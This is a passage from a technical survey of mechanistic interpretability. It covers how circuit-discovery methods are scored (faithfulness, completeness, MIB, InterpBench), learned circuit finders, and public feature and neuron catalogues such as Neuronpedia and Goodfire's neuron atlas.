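Different discovery methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour, so researchers need a way to tell which circuit is right. They can check whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which works for any model. Or they can build a model that implements a circuit they chose and check whether a method finds it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

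The usual score is faithfulness, which is 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use this calculation for their 85% threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% for the IOI circuit without subtracting the ablated model's logit difference. Their method would give 3.3 / 4.0, or about 0.83, in this example.

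Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that lower the score of the correct answer. With a logit difference of 7.5, the circuit in the example would have a faithfulness of 2.

A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough for a behaviour. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful but omits B. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked for completeness, which means the circuit and the full model should respond alike when both lose the same parts. The circuit with only A fails this test because removing A destroys the behaviour in the circuit but doesn't change it in the full model, where B is still enough. In symbols, a circuit C of a model M is complete if |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of parts of C, where F is the score on the task. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit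 form about 67 million such sets, so a tester can only try a sample.

The full model is faithful and complete, but it explains nothing. Minimality rules it out by requiring that removing any part of the circuit has an effect, at least once some other parts are gone. That qualification allows for redundancy. If heads A and B are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing A after B does.

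Most benchmarks measure faithfulness at a given circuit size and do not test completeness directly.

### Models with built-in circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on one position becomes an MLP block, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP block marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not, and an attention head then averages the marks.

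Tracr converts the program into a graph of operations and computes which values each variable can take. It then replaces each operation with a block from a hand-made library, places each block in a layer after the blocks it depends on, and writes out the weights. Every variable gets its own part of the residual stream.

The builders know which edges belong to the circuit, so they can score a discovery method's output. Precision is the share of returned edges that are in the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method returned. If the circuit has 10 edges and a method returns 12, of which 6 are correct, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.6.

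Testers often score methods that rank edges by AUROC, the chance that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The AUROC can make a method look better than it is when the circuit is a small part of the model. For example, if a model has 262 edges, 15 of them in the circuit, a method that ranks 13 wrong edges first and the 15 right ones next has an AUROC of 0.95. But a researcher who keeps the top 15 edges gets only two right ones.

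Compiled models look very unlike trained ones. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out, most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to implement known circuits. They assigned each operation of a compiled model to a particular head or MLP block in the new model, and left some heads without a role. Training then rewarded the new model for three things:

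- giving the right answer,
- responding to a patch on an assigned part as the compiled model would,
- keeping its output unchanged when the patch is on a part with no role.

They added the last requirement to an existing technique. Without it, the parts meant to have no role ended up affecting the output. Training continued until the model passed every patching test on the validation data. The collection has 86 models, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit in six layers of four heads each.

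The weights of these models are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models. Gupta and colleagues also pruned both kinds of model with ACDC at a range of thresholds. Across these thresholds, the new models' accuracy followed that of ordinary models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

On the 16 main models, ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly in AUROC, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing (a learned-mask method) that masks whole components. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. EAP's poor result may come from how these models were trained. EAP relies on gradients at a single point, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every test.

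More generally, built-in circuits may be unlike the ones that natural training produces. Each InterpBench model is tiny and performs one algorithm, while a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. The training also discourages backup mechanisms outside the assigned parts, like those GPT-2 small has for its name movers. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero, some parts outside the circuit affected the output, and they concede that the circuits may not be entirely true. However, this method, zero ablation, is itself unreliable.

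The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found that 48 of the 84 models they considered had the same circuit as one of eight others, once they had merged each head's separate inputs as the benchmark does. When they tried to add models for 30 more programs, 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. The collection is therefore limited to circuits that this training method can produce. Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as a worst-case test, since a method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to be right about large ones. But success on InterpBench doesn't show that a method will work on GPT-2.

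### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up and results of a competition that used MIB.

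The circuit track has four tasks:

- IOI,
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits,
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt,
- grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a harder set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses a model on a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on it, which leaves 11 model-task combinations if addition and subtraction count as one task. MIB supplies a fixed corrupted prompt for every example, so all methods use the same contrast. Part of the test data is private. For IOI, the private prompts contain names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test prompts.

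A participant uploads a score for every edge. MIB turns the scores into nine circuits, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges, and measures the faithfulness of each. It then summarises the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size, its CPR would be 0.8 and its CMD 0.2. If they had a faithfulness of 2 at every size, its CPR would be 2, but its CMD would be 1, which is worse than the roughly 0.7 that random circuits get.

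Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that cause mistakes. CMD therefore matters more for a catalogue that aims to describe what a model does.

In the original comparison, gradient-based attribution and learned masks did better than other approaches. The table gives private-test results for IOI, including three entries from the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop's shared task.

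| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The CMD and CPR in the same row often cannot describe the same circuits. The hybrid ensemble, for example, has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 2.43, but a set of circuits with that CMD could have a CPR of at most 1.03. The same method can yield one set of circuits that imitates the model and another that outperforms it, so a catalogue entry would have to state which kind it contains.

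Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The hybrid ensemble averages scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. Stable-edge selection recomputes EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the data and drops edges that help in some samples and hurt in others. It then keeps a fixed share of the most helpful edges and fills the rest of the circuit with edges that have the largest effects in either direction. Path scoring, which estimates the effect of whole routes from input to output, did well on GPT-2 small but failed on Qwen.

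Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. There were also few results for larger models. The ensembles ran only on GPT-2 small and Qwen, and none of the three teams submitted results for the harder ARC questions. On those questions in Llama-3.1, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.18, better than the 0.22 and 0.37 for two versions of EAP-IG. On multiple choice in the same model, stable-edge selection scored 0.45, against 0.09 for EAP. A method's performance on IOI therefore poorly predicts its performance elsewhere.

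The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers kept using MIB to test new methods. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports results comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG, partly on MIB's prompts. In that comparison, EAP-IG's CMD on IOI was already between 0.01 and 0.03, which leaves almost no room to improve.

CPR still separates methods, but a higher score can be misleading. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), also from 2026. On MIB's public test data, MAttr had the higher CPR and an untuned JuntaLearner had the better CMD. Most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from the part of the curve where faithfulness exceeds 1, meaning the circuit performs the task more strongly than the model it is meant to explain.

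CMD is also insensitive to failures on small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of a model's edges cover only 1% of the size axis, so a method could fail completely on all of them and add just 0.01 to its CMD. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, already more than most people would want to read. Yet methods can differ most on small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of the same size in several models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC and EAP-IG had performed equally well on InterpBench, but in the four larger models in this comparison, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy and EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed between 1.5 and 5 times as many edges as ACDC to be comparably faithful.

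### Finding variables, and testing feature dictionaries

MIB's other track tests hypotheses about variables that a model computes, such as whether an addition carries a one or which position in a list holds the right answer. A participant supplies a way to transform an activation vector and names the dimensions of the transformed vector that hold the variable. MIB then replaces the values in those dimensions with values from a run on another prompt and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The score is the percentage of cases in which it does. Besides arithmetic and multiple choice, the track uses RAVEL, a dataset about cities, where the variables are a city's country, continent and language.

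Arad and colleagues report a comparison that is directly relevant to catalogues of learned features. It uses DBM, a method that learns which dimensions to copy, choosing among either the plain dimensions of the activation vector, which MIB calls neurons, or SAE features. Averaged over layers, plain dimensions scored higher than SAE features in all 12 combinations of model and variable. In Gemma-2, they scored 84% against 73% for the answer to a multiple-choice question, but only 66% against 64% for a city's continent. When only the best layer counts, SAE features scored slightly higher in a few cases. SAE features may still be easier to label, but on these tasks they gave no better access to the variables than the raw activations did.

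DAS, which learns its own directions from labelled examples, was usually better than either. In Gemma-2, it succeeded 95% of the time at copying an answer to a multiple-choice question. The one team that entered this track in 2025 extended DAS with non-linear functions. On the country variable in Llama-3.1, both of its methods scored 70%, up from 58% for ordinary DAS. There was no such gain on the carried-one variable, where the only result was 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues also caution that a flexible enough function may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use.

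Other benchmarks score dictionaries directly. SAEBench runs a range of tests on SAEs trained on real language models. SynthSAEBench generates artificial activations from features its designers chose, so a tester can count how many of those features an SAE recovers. It does for dictionaries roughly what InterpBench does for circuits, and its usefulness also depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

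### Learning to find circuits

ACDC, EAP and edge pruning start from scratch for every new model and behaviour. A catalogue covering thousands of these combinations might take less work to build if a program could learn from known circuits. Two projects tried this in 2026.

Tan and colleagues' Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) trains a graph neural network, a network that passes information along the connections of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They argue that scoring edges separately misses interactions. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the effects of patching two edges one at a time and δ₁₂ is the effect of patching both, the interaction is

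I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

When either edge alone is enough for the behaviour, δ₁ and δ₂ are both zero but δ₁₂ is large. Scoring each edge separately cannot capture this, but GCL can use what it has learned about one edge when it scores another.

For every edge, GCL receives the clean and corrupted activations and the gradient. These are enough to calculate EAP's score, so GCL has at least as much information as EAP. Tan and colleagues trained GCL on 25 model-task pairs with known circuits, most of them from InterpBench, and tested it on 16 others. They grouped related pairs so that no test pair shared a program or circuit with a training pair.

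In the main evaluation, which compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, GCL had a median AUROC of 0.946, below EAP-IG and slightly above ACDC and EAP. GCL's score fell to 0.926 when Tan and colleagues removed the connections between edges, so the graph structure helped. But GCL came last of these four methods when they counted every possible threshold. The table gives the AUROCs for every possible threshold, and the precision and recall of circuits no larger than the true one. All figures are medians except CMD, which is a mean.

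| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |

The recall scores are the most worrying result here for anyone planning a catalogue. The best method typically found fewer than 60% of the true edges, even though the models were tiny and the evaluation limited each circuit to the true circuit's size, which nobody would know in practice. ACDC's circuits still had a very low CMD, so a circuit can closely imitate a model's behaviour without having the right edges.

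GCL must be trained on labelled circuits, which at present come only from artificial models. Tan and colleagues did not test it on naturally trained models. They also do not claim that it needs less computation than EAP, because GCL has to gather the same activations and gradients before its own network runs.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find circuits in a natural model, GPT-2 small. A policy (a network that selects actions) removes edges in batches of up to 30, or all of a component's outgoing edges at once, until it selects a stop action. The reward increases as the circuit shrinks, with a large penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka measures faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of two KL divergences from the full model's output, that of the circuit's output over that of the output when every edge is cut. These values are not comparable with those based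 on logit difference.

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, covering four variants each of IOI, the Greater-Than task and the completion of Python documentation. He then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, acronyms and simple logic problems. Reported faithfulness ranged from 0.83 on a simple syllogism to nearly 1 on gendered pronouns, with circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. After 80 more rounds of training on each new behaviour, faithfulness ranged from 0.89 to 0.995 and the circuits had 290 to 700 edges. Policies trained from scratch for 200 rounds usually ended with larger circuits, by a median factor of 1.65, so the pretrained policy had learned something general about pruning.

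Khadka also ablated the circuit from the full model, which destroyed the behaviour. This partly tests completeness, because a spare mechanism outside the circuit would have preserved the behaviour. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of zero. For the six new behaviours with published circuits, the policy found most or all of the components that earlier researchers had named, such as 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. This comparison measures recall but not precision, and high recall is easier to achieve with a circuit of hundreds of edges, which can touch a large share of the model's 156 components.

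The policy did not beat existing methods. For each of ten behaviours, Khadka looked for the smallest ACDC circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. On nine, that circuit was smaller than the policy's, often several times smaller. For gendered pronouns, ACDC needed 67 edges and the policy needed 390. The exception was recalling capital cities, where ACDC's faithfulness never rose above 0.72. EAP-IG used far less compute than either method, but it needed thousands of edges on some behaviours.

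Running the frozen policy takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC. Training the policy took around 600,000 passes, so it would have to process roughly a hundred behaviours before it used fewer passes overall than ACDC. The extra training on a new behaviour takes another 40,000 passes, more than ACDC uses in total.

The policy also depends on EAP-IG, which first reduces GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. The policy improves on that ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size built from EAP-IG's top scores, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. But the policy cannot recover an edge outside the 3,000. Khadka had to exclude induction, a well-studied behaviour in which a model continues a sequence it has seen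 earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required a starting set of about 16,000 edges, half of the model's edges.

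## Public catalogues of neurons, features and circuits

Public catalogues consist mainly of neurons and features with short labels. Programs can produce these entries in bulk more easily than circuits. The largest catalogue for language models is Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin started in 2023. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. In an early experiment, visitors wrote explanations of neurons, and language models scored the explanations.

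By November 2026, Neuronpedia had more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and visitors could search 50 million features and other vectors. The same month it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community, so at most about 15% of these neurons have one.

Its list of models has 43 entries, counting base and instruction-following versions separately. Google's Gemma models account for 21 of them and Alibaba's Qwen models for 12. The rest include GPT-2 small, three of Meta's Llama models and both sizes of Olmo 3. The only Pythia entry is the 70-million-parameter model, and the list includes no intermediate checkpoints of any model.

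### What an entry shows

Neuronpedia identifies each feature by a model, a dictionary and a number. For example, feature 36853 in the dictionary 32-RESID-BATCHTOPK-65K for Qwen3-32B is labelled "parts or units". The dictionary is an SAE with about 65,000 features for the residual stream at layer 32. The feature's entry also lists the labelling method, the language model that wrote the label (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), the path to the dictionary's files, and the source of the example texts. The examples come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from a version of the Pile. That is about 2.1 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would have about two examples.

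The main part of an entry is a dashboard with four kinds of evidence:

- the passages on which the feature fires most strongly,
- its top logits, the tokens whose scores it raises most when it writes to the residual stream,
- its density, the share of tokens on which it fires,
- a box where visitors can type new text and see whether the feature fires.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the text box was included because a feature's strongest examples can be misleading. Suppose all the top examples for a feature come from legal contracts. The feature might respond to legal language, or to numbered clauses in any document. Typing in a recipe with numbered steps would help to tell which.

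An entry like this has most of the information a reader needs to identify the feature, including the dictionary. But the dashboard does not show what the model would do without the feature. Neuronpedia has a separate steering tool that lets visitors strengthen or weaken a feature and read the resulting text.

### Circuits on Neuronpedia

Since June 2025, visitors to the site have also been able to make attribution graphs with circuit-tracer. They type a prompt and get a graph within seconds, with the catalogue's label on each feature. Lin (*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025) counted almost 5,000 graphs that month, and Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 by August. At first the site could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B.

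Researchers can upload graphs of other models, or graphs made with other software. Neuronpedia publishes a schema that defines the fields a graph file must contain, and a validator that lists errors and missing fields. Early uploads included a graph of GPT-2 small from the company Goodfire and one of a four-layer model from EleutherAI. Because the graphs share a format, other people's tools can read all of them. One such tool, circuit-motifs, looks for small patterns of connections that recur within a graph.

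The validator checks only the format, so a graph with a wrong explanation can pass. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as hypotheses that researchers should test with interventions. The graphs being counted are therefore hypotheses, many of them about prompts that a visitor tried once.

One of the gaps in the original method is that it treats attention patterns as fixed. A newer kind of graph addresses this with attention features called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which were added by OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that these graphs show which pairs of features make a Lorsa feature attend from one position to another. When they announced the graphs in April 2026, Neuronpedia could generate them for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

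### Large dictionary releases

Most of the 50 million searchable vectors come from dictionaries that companies and independent researchers trained and gave away. The table lists some of the main releases on Neuronpedia.

| Release | Who trained it | Model | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 | SAE and transcoder features |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS | Llama-3.1-8B | SAE features |
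| Llama Scope R1 | OpenMOSS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SAE features |
| Qwen Scope | Alibaba | Qwen models, including Qwen3.5-9B | SAE features |
| Llama 3.3 70B SAE | Goodfire | Llama-3.3-70B, instruction-following version | SAE features |
| Olmo 3 SAEs | David Chanin (7B), Bartosz Cywinski (32B) | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | SAE features |

Gemma Scope 2 is useful for comparing models within a family, because Neuronpedia lists Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and an instruction-following version. Llama Scope R1 lets researchers compare a Llama model with a version of it that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Alibaba, which trained the Qwen models, released Qwen Scope in May 2026. One of its dictionaries, for layer 15 of Qwen3.5-9B, has about 64,000 features, according to its name on Neuronpedia.

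Training dictionaries takes a lot of data. Lindsey and colleagues estimate 130 terabytes for a small Llama model, a figure that can be reconstructed from the model's 16 layers and its vectors of 2,048 numbers. A transcoder learns from the input and output of an MLP block, so every token requires 16 × 2 × 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes per token, or 131 terabytes for a billion tokens. This is about 26 times the five terabytes that Neuronpedia reports for its whole catalogue.

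Most researchers avoid storing activations by generating them during training. This limits shuffling, which mixes tokens from many documents in each training batch. Lindsey and colleagues found that removing shuffling entirely made training less stable but had little effect on the finished transcoders.

Memory is harder to save, especially for cross-layer transcoders. Each of their features has a separate output direction for its own layer and every later one. A 12-layer model therefore needs 78 sets of output directions, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders, and a 48-layer model needs 1,176 compared with 48. Lindsey and colleagues report that larger models quickly become too big for a machine with eight processors. Training on more than one machine requires fast connections between the machines.

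### Automatic labels

Cataloguers use language models to write the labels because there are millions of features to describe. A program runs the model under study over a large body of text and saves the passages on which each feature activates most strongly. It then gives a second language model those passages, with the feature's activation on each token, and asks for a short description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline that writes and scores such descriptions.

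The label depends on what the labelling model receives. Neuronpedia's original method, adapted from OpenAI's work on neurons, used only the top passages. Lin gives examples of its failures. It described one transcoder feature in Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of locations, political words and code, although the feature's top logits were all cities. It labelled another feature "citation numbers", but the next token in every top passage was "8". That feature was predicting an 8, which was hard to infer from the text that activated it.

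Lin's newer method also gives the labelling model the top logits and a list of the tokens that immediately follow the strongest activations. It labelled these two features "cities" and "say 8". Lin acknowledges that the method may be worse at recognising subtle patterns in longer text, because it often works from lists of tokens without their context.

Two common ways to score a label are simulation and detection. In simulation, another language model is given the label and a passage, and estimates the feature's activation on every token. The score is usually the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. In detection, the model is given the label and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Detection takes less compute because it needs one answer per passage instead of one per token.

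### What label scores miss

Both tests measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires, but the "say 8" feature shows that a label can be right about the input and still leave out the effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives a clearer example. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B raises the score of "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Someone looking only at the inputs could reasonably conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions.

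A score also depends on the passages in the test. If they all come from the strongest activations, a label can score well but be wrong about the weaker ones, which are usually more common. A single label may cover only one of a neuron's several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses this by breaking a neuron's activations into small pieces of meaning, grouping the pieces, and revising each description after checking it against the neuron. Its descriptions predicted activations significantly better than descriptions a model wrote in one pass.

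Many labels may have no score. For example, Neuronpedia's entry for one feature of Pythia-70M gives the label 'the word "including."', generated by GPT-4o mini, and shows "No Scores". The label may well be right, but readers have to test it before relying on it.

An accurate label can still be of little use to an auditor. A June 2026 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls many SAE features "boring" because they concern syntax or the choice of particular words. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. The update describes an experiment with SAEs that work on the average activation over each conversation turn, which leaves far fewer activations to interpret.

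### Goodfire's neuron atlas

In November 2026, Goodfire published a study and an atlas of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of an MoE model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can study such neurons directly, without first training a dictionary.

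Each neuron has two input directions, a gate g and a second direction u. On an input x, its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is active, and u·x determines the sign. The neuron adds its activation a times its output direction to the residual stream, so a negative activation moves the stream in the opposite direction. A neuron can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so a catalogue may need two labels for it.

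Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the MoE activations to zero, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would be a rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable.

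For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model drive its strong activations and which later parts use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

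AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Another test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, counting only damage the procedure could undo. A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

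The 95% is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 1,000 random passages, the judge would probably flag the right one, but also about 50 others. Comparing against random text also makes the test easier, because a description as broad as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. The 73% result is stronger evidence, since it requires predicting the size of each activation and measures the effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, so it doesn't test everything a neuron does.

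### Neurons or learned features

Before Goodfire's study, its co-author Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026 that divided the field. He recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2–4%. He credits better tools and modern architectures for the difference between the two projects' results.

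Cammarata also rejects superposition as the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. He argues that neurons extend from one meaning to neighbouring ones as they learn. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata's percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A cataloguer who ignores weak activations would label it "the Titanic", while one who includes them would need a broader label or several. He acknowledges this and asks readers to treat the numbers as a rough guide.

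Several researchers objected to the essay. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a researcher could know what almost every neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

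*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) later tested parts of the argument by repeating Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep if its loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still much higher than the 7.8% Goodfire reported for its MoE model. The number of neurons needed per token, however, rose about twentyfold. Tracing a computation requires following the active neurons, so larger models are harder to trace.

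Other results favour neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, so labels for its effects could use the same terms throughout a model. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a person could still understand the mechanism, though no single neuron's entry would describe all of it.

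The case for neurons may apply only to MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. If she is right, neurons are a reasonable unit for cataloguing what MLP blocks compute, but cataloguing the residual stream would still require learned features or something like them. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, takes a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, where he predicts separate tools for the residual stream, MLP blocks and attention.

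On present evidence, short descriptions can capture much of what neurons do when they fire strongly. Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, and results from Goodfire and from Shone and Dunlap also support using neurons. Learned features are still worth keeping, because in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test they picked out specific two-word phrases, which neurons almost never did. But neurons are more practical to catalogue because they come with the model, so entries by different teams refer to the same units.

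testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares Goodfire's claims with the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone has seen it. This sets a higher standard than Goodfire's tests. A label that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text could fail on the unusual inputs that matter most in an audit.

### Attention heads and weights

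Like neurons, attention heads are part of the model itself, but there are far fewer of them. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, HeadVis, a tool from Anthropic researchers, covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models and lets visitors rank a model's heads by induction score, previous-token score, attention entropy or self-attention. A head with a high induction score attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

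These measures mean the same thing in every model, so a researcher can look for induction heads in all 37 without matching features across models. But they describe only where a head attends, not what it copies or whether the model's output depends on that head. They would not distinguish a name mover head in the indirect object identification circuit from another head that attends to the same name but does something else with it.

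Catalogues also omit attention heads from some layers of newer models. HeadVis lists heads in only 16 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, every fourth one from layer 3 to layer 63. The other layers presumably use a form of linear attention, which has no ordinary attention pattern to display.

A mechanism may also be spread over several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore take pieces of the weights as their units. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

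W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, summed over the subcomponents c

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, V_c, and writes to another, U_c. On an input x it contributes U_c(V_c·x), so it has no effect when x has no component along V_c. VPD trains the subcomponents so that the model needs as few as possible on any one input and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output.

The phrase "any combination" matters because the effects of subcomponents can cancel out. Suppose two subcomponents that seem unnecessary contribute +3 and −3 to a logit. Removing either one changes the logit by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the seemingly unnecessary parts together would miss them. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training VPD searches for the ones that change the model's output the most.

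Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The resulting subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features. They also balanced sparsity and accuracy better, at least under the standard training objectives. In the attention layers, subcomponents typically spanned several heads, and one pair jointly detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the expected effect.

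Linsefors, also a co-author of the VPD paper, points out that the method found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. She takes this as further evidence against superposition there. But the model is about 500 times smaller than the one in Goodfire's atlas, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not show that VPD works at the larger scale.

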